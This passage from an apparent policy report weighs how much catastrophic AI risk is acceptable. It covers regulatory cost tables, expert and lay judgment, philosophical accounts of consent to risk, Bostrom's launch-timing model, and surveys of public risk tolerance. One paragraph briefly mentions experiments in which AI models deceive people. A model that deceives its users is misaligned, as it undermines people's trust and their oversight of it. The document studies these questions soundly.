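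### Misdirected priorities and lost lives

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court the following year, argued that public fear makes regulators spend enormous sums on small risks. Pildes and Sunstein reprint his table of what US regulations cost for each premature death they prevent, in 1990 dollars. These are five of its entries:

| Regulation | Cost per death prevented |
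|---|---|
| Safer steering columns in cars | $0.1 million |
| Ban on flammable children's sleepwear | $0.8 million |
| Ban on asbestos | $110.7 million |
| Ban on disposing of hazardous waste on land | $4.2 billion |
| Treating wood-preserving chemicals as hazardous waste | $5.7 trillion |

The asbestos ban cost about 1,100 times as much per life saved as the steering-column rule, so the same money could have saved far more people if there were other opportunities as cheap as that rule. On this view, indulging lay criteria leads to more deaths. The same objection applies to caution about AI, which could delay treatments for people who are dying now.

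The table does not show that lay criteria are mistaken, although no criterion in this section could plausibly justify spending 57 million times as much to save one person as another. Nobody asked the public whether choice or fairness was worth $4.2 billion per life, and someone who would pay three times as much to prevent a death from an imposed risk as one from a chosen risk could object to almost every large gap in the table. Pildes and Sunstein agree that such gaps may reflect confusion or pressure from interest groups, but they also point to criticism of the figures. Breyer's evidence is strongest against people who apply their criteria without learning what else the money could do.

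Stephen Breyer proposed that a small group of expert civil servants set priorities across agencies. At Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that Americans would change their values if they saw the cost-benefit analysis.

A different objection comes from psychology. In *Some Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Risk Regulation*, Noll and Krier (1990) start from the finding that most people do not evaluate risks as standard decision theory assumes. For example, the availability heuristic makes people more alarmed after a vivid accident, and politicians respond to the alarm. They suggest that officials "strike when the iron is cold" by waiting until the alarm has passed to make policy. For AI, this is an argument for choosing an acceptable level of risk before the first serious accident, especially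 since there may be no time to choose one afterwards.

Departing from the standard theory is not always an error. Suppose you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. If the choice is instead between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. The theory forbids this combination, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both. The economist Maurice Allais once got Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, to violate it in this way over lunch. Camerer (1990), in *Comment on Noll and Krier*, recalls the story and adds that devotion to the theory "sometimes produces unappealing choices".

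Someone who would pay more to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10% also places special value on certainty. They may be making a mistake, or they may reasonably want to stop worrying.

### Do experts judge values better?

When evaluating risk, experts are more likely than laypeople to consider benefits and dangers together, and they know which alternatives exist. This helps them apply values consistently, but it does not show which values are right.

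Experts disagree about values more than we would expect if expertise brought knowledge of the right ones. Of the 150 toxicologists in the Canadian survey, 33% agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, and 55% disagreed. After reading a summary of the evidence on a chemical that contaminates rubber teats for babies' bottles, about 49% disagreed that using it in the teats was acceptable, 25% agreed, and the rest had no opinion. Part of this split was factual, because the toxicologists also differed about how toxic the chemical was. Only 31% thought that decisions about health risks should be left to experts.

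Experts may have interests of their own, but laypeople can also make clear mistakes about risk. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compares how 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questions. Many of the residents seemed to think that any exposure to a cancer-causing chemical, however small, would almost certainly harm them, and 30% did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about.

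The toxicologists' answers varied with their employer. About 49% of academic toxicologists and 53% of those in government agreed that if there is evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Only 22% of those in industry agreed. If anything, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general slightly more than their colleagues did, and became more doubtful only when a test found cancer. The gap was smaller in Canada, where 42% of toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with 58% in universities and 56% in government.

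This does not prove that working for a chemical company changed anyone's mind, because people who think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for one. The Canadian researchers warn that industrial toxicologists also had different professional experience. Sunstein adds that toxicologists disagreed with each other far less than they disagreed with the public. Even if an employee's reading of the evidence is biased, it may still be more accurate than a layperson's.

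The surveys included no AI developers, but AI safety researchers face a very similar problem. When they find that a model deceives people in an artificial experiment, they have to judge whether it would do so in ordinary use, much as toxicologists judge whether a chemical that harms rats will harm humans. The toxicologists' answers are a reason to ask people outside the company that developed the model to make that judgment too.

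The parallel has limits, because some people join AI companies out of worry about the technology. The heads of several leading companies have spoken publicly of a large risk of extinction, which would be surprising if they were determined to see their product as harmless. If working for an AI company biases people, it may do so by making them willing to accept a risk they admit is large. The toxicology surveys measured how employers' staff interpreted evidence of harm, so they cannot show whether this happens.

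## Does imposing catastrophic AI risk require people's consent?

A surgeon who knows exactly how dangerous an operation is must still get the patient's consent before performing it. Consent distinguishes "life-saving surgery from felonious assault with a deadly weapon", as the philosopher Douglas MacLean (2012) writes in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*. The surgeon may not overrule a patient's refusal, even if the patient's reasons are poor.

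If something similar holds for AI, laypeople have a claim to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, even if they judge it poorly. Being unbiased and correctly estimating the risk at 1% would not entitle experts to expose anyone else to it.

Suppose that a few companies want to release an AI system without asking the people it would affect. The system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, it will bring wealth and new medicines, but unevenly. A shareholder in San Francisco will become very rich. A woman in Lyon with incurable cancer will have a 50% chance of a cure. A farmer in Malawi who never uses AI will get slightly cheaper medicine.

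### Why not require consent for every risk?

No society could live by the simplest rule, that nobody may endanger other people without their permission, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the other residents' chances of dying, so under this rule every resident could veto everyone else's driving and most other activities. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

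The opposite rule would require no consent as long as total benefits exceed total harms. The same entry gives an example in which a government must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or each of 100 people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so under this rule the government should expose the one person, who will very probably die so that the others can avoid a small risk.

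A compromise would be to require consent only above some level of risk. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. With about 240 million drivers and 340 million residents, the average driver has less than a one in a trillion chance of killing any particular person in a given year. The AI system's 1% risk is more than ten billion times larger, so almost any threshold would require consent for the AI system but not for driving.

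The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that anyone could justify such a threshold. People who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they set no minimum harm, and Nozick saw no better reason to set a minimum probability. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

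A threshold also gives different answers depending on what it applies to. All American drivers together expose each resident to about a 1% chance of dying on the road over an 80-year life, as large as the risk from the AI system. If driving is acceptable and the AI system is not, the size of the risk to each person cannot be the only reason.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

The AI system has a 99% chance of not killing the farmer, and if it doesn't kill her, it is not obvious what she could complain about. Steigleder (2012) reviews several answers in *Risk and Rights*. Fear is a poor answer, because many people would never know about the danger.

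The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued that a risk is not itself a harm. If 25% of workers who breathe a toxin fall ill, that may be because a quarter of them have a vulnerability to it. Each worker either has the vulnerability or does not, and "25%" describes what we know about the group. Perry still thought that risks could infringe people's rights, because people have an interest in their lives and health being secure, as well as in life and health themselves.

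John Oberdiek argued in a 2009 article and a 2017 book that imposing a risk takes away people's safe options. If somebody buries a mine in a field, a walker may cross the field unhurt, but the mine still left her fewer safe paths. This seems the best account of why a farmer who never touches a computer could complain about an AI system that could kill everyone. A walker who knows about the mine can go round the field, but the farmer cannot avoid the risk from the AI system.

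The philosopher Carl Cranor warns against justifying public risks by comparing them with private ones such as mountain climbing, according to *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*. AI companies impose risk on other people, whereas climbers choose it for themselves. Starr's ratio estimated how much more risk people tolerate when it is voluntary, and Cranor's point would stand even if people tolerated both kinds equally.

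### Paying people for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered whether compensation could replace consent. A society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone harmed, or allow it only if that person compensates everyone exposed to the danger.

Compensating actual victims is often the sensible arrangement. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that banning highly beneficial activities would mean giving up a great deal, and that a duty to compensate is likely to be a large part of any compromise. But after extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company that owed compensation only to actual victims would have a financial reason to avoid small accidents, but its only financial reason to avoid extinction would be its own survival. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and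 Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk more damage than anyone could realistically repair. That principle would rule out an AI system that risks causing extinction.

The companies could instead pay everyone in advance. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American. Paying that much to 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, six or seven times the world's yearly output. The farmer has as much life to lose as the shareholder, and might accept much less only because she is poor.

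Nozick also pointed out that if compensation leaves people exactly as well off as they were, whoever imposes the risk keeps all the profit. People who can refuse the risk can bargain for a share of that profit, so a right to consent is worth more than a right to compensation.

### Rights that good reasons can override

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose essays appeared as *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* in 1986, distinguished between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who, to rescue a drowning child, takes a neighbour's boat without asking infringes the neighbour's property right but does not violate it, because the rescue justifies the act. The rescuer may still owe the neighbour for any damage.

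On this view, the farmer has a right not to be endangered by the companies, but a good enough reason could override it. Thomson's distinction avoids paralysis but leaves open which reasons are good enough. The Encyclopedia entry calls this question the exemption problem.

Steigleder's solution gives weight to both the freedom of people who create risks and the safety of those who bear them. We could not forbid some risks, such as those of normal driving, without severely restricting everyone's freedom. Other risks threaten people's well-being so much that nobody may impose them without sufficient reason, and a 1% chance of killing everyone is surely one of them.

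Making the shareholder richer is not a sufficient reason to endanger the farmer. Saving the woman in Lyon is a much better reason, but Steigleder's ranking of rights does not settle her case, because lives are at stake on both sides. The ranking permits taking a boat to save a life because life matters more than property. Steigleder also holds that no one may sacrifice one person even for a large number of others. If that rule covers risks as well as certain deaths, the companies could not justify endangering the farmer by the number of patients they expect to save.

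### Consenting to institutions

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thought that consent was the most promising way to justify risks that a central authority imposes, but that nobody could obtain it from large numbers of people. He therefore considered weaker kinds of consent, including the consent a reasonable person would give, and described three models. He warned that the more risks a model can justify, the more controversial it is.

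People can consent to institutions instead of individual decisions. A French citizen does not approve each new bridge or vaccine, but can vote out the government that does. This gives the woman in Lyon some say over AI, because her government helps make European rules. The farmer has almost none, because Malawi's voters did not choose the AI companies or the governments that regulate them.

A more ambitious approach is to consider what people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. The economist John Harsanyi supposed that the choosers have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the option with the highest expected welfare. Jones's planner chooses in much the same way, and would accept a 1% risk in return for 10% growth at γ = 2. The philosopher John Rawls supposed that the choosers know nothing about their chances, and concluded that they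 would make the worst position in society as good as possible. Rawls's rule offers little help here, because the worst position is an early death whether or not the companies go ahead.

The Encyclopedia entry doubts that these thought experiments help much with real risks, because not knowing who you are is very different from not knowing whether a machine is safe. A simpler objection comes from medicine, where doctors ask patients who are awake, and rely on what a reasonable patient would want only when the patient is unconscious and the case is urgent.

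### A fair exchange of risks

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that people may exchange risks. For example, you may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way. Hansson, who returned to this idea in a 2013 book, also allows exchanges of different kinds of risk, so a person who lives near a power station may benefit from a chemical plant near someone else. On his criterion, a society may expose people to a risk if its overall distribution of risks and benefits is fair and leaves them better off.

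This explains the puzzle about the roads. Most Americans impose about as much risk by driving as they bear, and those who do not drive still depend on ambulances and deliveries. The farmer bears the same 1% risk as the shareholder, but she gets a tiny part of the benefit and imposes no comparable risk on the shareholder.

Hansson's criterion is useful because the companies could do something about their failure to meet it. They could supply the medicines free in poor countries, give up part of their profits, or let the people they endanger take part in the decision.

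The test leaves room for dispute about what "better off" means. A modern economy as a whole benefits nearly everyone, so a company could justify a terrible risk as part of that economy unless each large risk has to pass the test separately. The result also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. The AI system might leave the farmer better off than she would be with no AI at all, but worse off than she would be with a slower project that would bring the same medicines at a 0.1% risk.

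### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. It compares individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up, so many small benefits cannot outweigh one person's death. When an act imposes a risk, contractualists have to decide whether to consider people's objections before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*).

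Johann Frick (2015) illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would protect most of them completely, but each child would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because it failed. Judged *ex post*, about 1,000 children would die from the second choice, and each would have a stronger objection to it than any child with a paralysed leg would have to the first. Judged *ex ante*, a 99.9% chance of full health may well be the better prospect for every child. Frick argues for the *ex ante* view, and most parents would presumably choose the second vaccine.

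*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between *ex post* and *ex ante* contractualism as a dilemma, because the *ex post* view makes it hard to justify the risks of most public policy and the *ex ante* view may end up recommending much the same as cost-benefit analysis. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the *ex post* view is still workable. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes comparing both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

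Neither the *ex ante* nor the *ex post* view gives a comfortable answer about the AI system. Unlike the vaccine, which improves every child's prospects, the AI system improves some people's prospects and worsens others'. *Ex ante*, the farmer can object that she faces a 1% chance of death in return for very little. The woman in Lyon can object that if the companies hold back, she loses a 50% chance of survival. Her objection is about 50 times stronger, and because contractualists do not add objections up, it would still be stronger if 8 billion people shared the farmer's. A theory meant to stop the sum of many people's interests from overriding an individual's would then allow one dying patient's objection to justify imposing the risk on everyone else. *Ex post*, the farmer's death and the patient's death count equally, and contractualists again find it difficult to say why 8 billion deaths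 are worse than one.

Contractualists can reply that the companies would be endangering the farmer, whereas by holding back they would only be failing to rescue the patient. Most people see a moral difference here, though perhaps not one large enough to outweigh a ratio of 50 to 1. James Lenman (2008) instead judges those who impose a risk by whether they are really trying to keep everyone safe and taking reasonable precautions. Even if the risk were 1% in both cases, a company that released the system early to beat a competitor would fail this test, while one that had spent years making the system safer might pass.

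### People who cannot be asked

Nearly a third of the people alive are under 18. Parents can consent to an operation that is good for their child, but it is much less clear when adults may expose children to a risk mainly for other people's benefit. Medical researchers face this question whenever they want to run a trial with children, and *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats it as one case of the general problem of imposing risk without consent. Children also have the most years of life to lose and the most time to wait for a safer system.

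Future generations cannot consent to AI risks imposed today. Their expected gratitude is a poor substitute for consent, because only people for whom the decision went well could look back on it, and they would be equally grateful whether the risk had been 1% or 90%.

The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, have just over a fifth of the world's population. Even if every adult in both countries voted to accept the risk, nearly four fifths of the people at risk would have had no say.

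### Who has made this argument about AI

The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, is a precedent for risking everyone's lives without asking them. Manhattan Project physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recalls that three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though their report ended by recommending further work.

Häggström argues that AI companies are now doing something similar with a risk that is far less remote. He wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He does not demand consent from every individual, which would amount to a ban. Drawing on the debate about geoengineering, where a project to cool the climate would also affect nearly everyone, he concludes that medicine's idea of informed consent does not fit.

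Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece from 2026, calls it tyranny to build superintelligence without people's permission. It quotes a 2016 interview in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. No such board exists. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* attributes a similar principle to Starr, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends once the risk has been quantified.

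In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the best-known demand for public agreement, the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

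Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the early signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The letter now has more than 134,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute.

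The statement's two conditions match the division between assessing a risk and evaluating it. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe, and the public could still refuse it. The conditions also put the burden of proof on developers, because the prohibition stays if the public is never asked. But the statement does not specify which public must give "strong public buy-in", how large a majority is needed, or who would measure it.

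Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was OK, but that the institute had (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In its poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

### Does delay impose a risk too?

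The main reply is that refusing AI also kills people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI, now compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

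In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. When the risk is already low, Bostrom's models generally recommend launching as soon as possible, unless researchers are making AI safer exceptionally fast.

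This is a serious objection to treating delay as the safe choice. A 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths. About 170,000 people already die each day, which adds up to 80 million in about fifteen months. The comparison favors AI too much, because no invention would end all deaths at once. Still, the companies would not be taking a safe option away from the woman in Lyon, because she does not have one.

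Bostrom's comparison with heart patients raises the question of consent again, since those patients decide for themselves. He acknowledges that people's interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. He leaves out future generations and the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more than others. He also notes that his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

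In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that people have the preferences Bostrom's model assumes, and guesses that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess. But Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, and his models recommend somewhat longer delays when he allows for such caution.

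Another reply is that no person or institution can consent on behalf of humanity, since even the United Nations represents governments, many of them unelected. That is true, but it does not give the companies authority to consent for everyone. It is also a problem for supporters of a permanent ban, because nobody has the authority to refuse AI's potential medicines for everyone either. A temporary delay is easier to defend because the people who survive it can still choose either way, but it does not help those who die before the medicines arrive. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could shift development to secret projects or less careful developers, so that people would bear the risk anyway.

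### Could a poll or a vote count as consent?

In medical research, consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* takes this list from the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the 1970s. Opinion polls meet all three requirements poorly. Respondents usually get a sentence or two of information, and nobody checks whether they have understood it. They can refuse to answer, but refusing does not let them avoid the risk. A good sample of 1,000 people can show what share of a country would agree to the risk, but those 1,000 cannot consent for everyone else.

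Even in an ideal poll, informing people adequately would be a problem. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that for laypeople, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. Someone who agrees to a 1% chance of extinction has not agreed to a risk that experts estimate at 1% but that could be 20%. Anyone honestly asking for consent would have to explain how unreliable the estimate is.

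A vote is better because a campaign gives people time to learn and argue, every adult can take part, and the result binds those who asked for it. But MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, noted that it is hard to say what counts as consent when opinions are divided. If 60% of the world's adults voted to release the AI system, more than 2 billion would have voted against it or not voted, and the system would still endanger them. Häggström quotes Hansson's view that a procedure which leaves individuals "without the right to opt out" should not be called informed consent.

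It seems right, then, that a majority cannot waive a minority's claim the way a patient waives her own. Democracies often override minorities, on war and taxes as well as nuclear power. This is tolerable partly because the losers can try again at the next election, which they could not do after an extinction. That is a reason to require much more than a bare majority, as many countries do to change their constitutions. Häggström asks for a "solid majority" of the world's population.

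Even unanimous consent might not justify imposing catastrophic AI risk. Research ethics limits the risks that competent adults may accept for the sake of others, and *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* defends these limits. By analogy, voters who may endanger themselves might have no right to endanger their children.

A vote could make a decision about AI more legitimate, but it wouldn't amount to consent, and a poll would add less legitimacy than a vote. Polls can still be evidence against claims about what the public would accept. If Bostrom is right about most people's interests, many of them should agree to a substantial risk once they understand what they stand to gain. If they learn the facts and still refuse, a company can no longer say that it is only doing what reasonable people would have chosen.

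## What levels of AI risk do members of the public say they would accept?

Häggström guesses that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a chance of a far longer life, while Bostrom's models imply that most people should accept a much higher risk. Surveys could show which is closer to the public's view. But pollsters usually ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, and seldom ask how much risk they would accept.

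### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Many people think AI could destroy humanity. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A year earlier, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that only 25% of Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. The twenty-year limit may explain part of the gap, and a year of alarming news about AI may explain more.

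Some people give very high estimates of AI risk. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, two thirds of American adults put the chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards at 61% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, so its answers are a poor guide to the wider public's views.

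None of these answers shows the highest risk a person would accept. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters to choose between pausing, slowing, maintaining and accelerating AI development, but that choice depends on how large a person thinks the risk is as well as on their limit. To learn the limit, a researcher has to tell people the probability of harm and what they would get in return.

### An Australian survey with stated probabilities

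Researchers at the University of Queensland did this in the 2025 edition of their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians. Noetel, one of the university's psychologists, reports four results that bear on acceptable risk:

- 94% expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
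- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The 80% evidently do not accept a 5% risk when waiting would make it much lower. Their answer doesn't show that they would accept 0.5%, since they may want the risk to be even lower.

People who care only about the number of lives saved could also support the ten-year delay. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves 36 million lives on average. The forecasters quoted at the start of this report expect rapid AI progress to save about 1.15 million lives a year from three diseases, so a ten-year delay would mean about 11.5 million more deaths. A 50-year delay would mean about 57 million more deaths, which exceeds the 36 million lives it would save if it reduced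 the risk by the same amount. The majority who would still support it may consider a catastrophe worse than the same number of separate deaths. Or they may not have thought much about what 50 years without the benefits would mean, especially for people who are already old.

Of all the questions in these surveys, the 1% question is the closest to the gamble at the start of this report. Self-interest cannot explain why half the respondents refused. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years, and AI would add 20. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% chance of losing all 60 years is an average loss of about seven months, compared with a gain of 20 years.

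The Australians' refusal is also strict by economists' standards. In Jones's model, extending the average life from 100 to 120 years lowers the annual death rate from 1% to 0.83%. With γ = 2, this raises total welfare from 325 to about 356, so a planner should accept an extinction risk of up to about 9% for the longer lives alone. Half of the Australians set a limit no more than a ninth of that, even though they were also offered a stable climate.

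SARA's respondents may care more than Jones's planner does about the survival of everyone else. Some may also have doubted the 1% figure, since only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

Noetel does not say how many of the other half accepted the gamble and how many were unsure. If most of them accepted it, Häggström's guess is wrong, because they did so for a much smaller benefit than a chance of living to 1,000. But the two questions may not describe the same danger, since Noetel's article paraphrases SARA's questions and does not define a catastrophe or give the period over which the 1% would apply.

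### Is AI thousands of times riskier than people would accept?

Noetel's best-known claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect, going by forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier going by AI experts' estimates. For aviation, Noetel uses a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 deaths a year. For AI, the article gives a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

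A chance of catastrophe this century and a yearly number of deaths cannot be compared directly. Noetel compares the AI risk to five Dreamliner crashes every day. At about 330 people per aircraft, that is about 600,000 deaths a year, which is 4,000 times 150. The claim therefore seems to compare expected deaths per year.

The article does not show the calculation, but three steps come close to reproducing it:

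1. Convert the probability into deaths. In the 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If their chance of any catastrophe is 2%, that leaves 1.62% for lesser ones, which might each kill a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths are then 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.62% × 800 million ≈ 43 million.
2. Spread the deaths over the 75 years to 2100, which gives about 578,000 a year.
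3. Divide by aviation's 150 deaths a year, which gives about 3,900.

For AI experts, with a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, the same steps give 312 million expected deaths, or 4.2 million a year, and a ratio of about 28,000.

Each step involves a choice that can greatly change the result. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 394 aviation deaths on board in 2025 and an average of 198 a year from 2021 to 2025, as reported by InTravelReport (2026). Using the 2025 figure lowers the superforecasters' ratio from 3,900 to about 1,500. Leaving out extinction and counting every catastrophe as the loss of a tenth of humanity has a similar effect, because the 0.38% chance of extinction accounts for 70% of the expected deaths.

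The choice of unit matters even more. Comparing total deaths from AI and flying ignores that most people rarely fly, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone. If AI caused 578,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 14,000 a year. Someone who takes ten flights a year has about a 1 in 3 million risk of dying from flying, so AI is about 200 times riskier for them. If a day of living with AI counts as one flight, AI is only about six times riskier. The American regulator limits aircraft to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Applied to AI running day and night until 2100, that limit would allow about a 0.07% chance of catastrophe, and the forecasters' 2% is about 30 times that.

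AI is riskier than flying under all of these conversions, so Noetel is right that there is a gap. Its size depends on the conversion, and 4,000 is near the top of the range for the forecasters' estimates.

The aviation standard is also probably not the most risk people would accept. Respondents said what they expect of "AI systems", which they may have taken to mean chatbots or self-driving cars, and the question as Noetel reports it did not mention benefits. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of one by 2100 comes to about 107,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 700 times as many as aviation causes. If the half who did not refuse that risk accepted it, at least 44% of the sample both expected AI to be as safe as flying and accepted a risk hundreds of times greater. These answers could be consistent, because people generally accept more risk for a larger benefit.

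### Safety against speed and national lead

American pollsters have not usually stated probabilities, but several have asked people to choose between safety and something else they might want. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. *Trump and AI* (2026) includes a poll of 1,007 likely voters from the same week. Two older examples are a Harris poll from May 2025, in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), and a Fox News poll from December 2025.

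| Poll | Safer option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | Develop it quickly to speed breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Prioritise safety | Prioritise innovation | 76% to 12% |
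| Reuters, September 2026 | Ensure that AI is safe and responsible | Maintain a lead over other countries | 73% to 23% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI down | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |

In SARA, similarly, 72% of Australians wanted their government to put managing risks before driving innovation.

These majorities are large, and some of them differ little by party. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first. But respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, and Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

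The Reuters and Politico polls, taken within days of each other, both asked people to weigh safety against America's lead in AI. People in the Reuters poll favoured safety by three to one when asked which mattered more, but those in the Politico poll were divided on whether they would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Some may value safety less once they see what they would have to give up for it. Others may value it just as much but doubt that slowing down at home would provide it, if China went on to build the dangerous system instead. This doubt is a belief about how other countries would behave, so the Politico result does not measure the public's values alone.

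Polls that ask people to rate each goal separately reveal even less about trade-offs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate all three goals extremely important without having to choose among them.

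### Slowing down or stopping

How many people want to halt AI development depends heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll that month likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

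Support for stopping AI development is about twice as high when respondents have no middle option. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that more than two thirds of likely voters in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress agreed with a proposed law that would pause AI development until there are guardrails and ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Both proposals could attract people who would have chosen "slow down" if it had been offered, because a pause is closer to what they want than no change.

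In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey of 2,010 people, "balanced" regulation was the most popular choice, but 69% chose strict rules when that option was removed. The lack of a middle option may also have affected the results of SARA, where 74% said they feared too little regulation and 26% too much. Someone content with moderate rules would have had to pick one of those worries.

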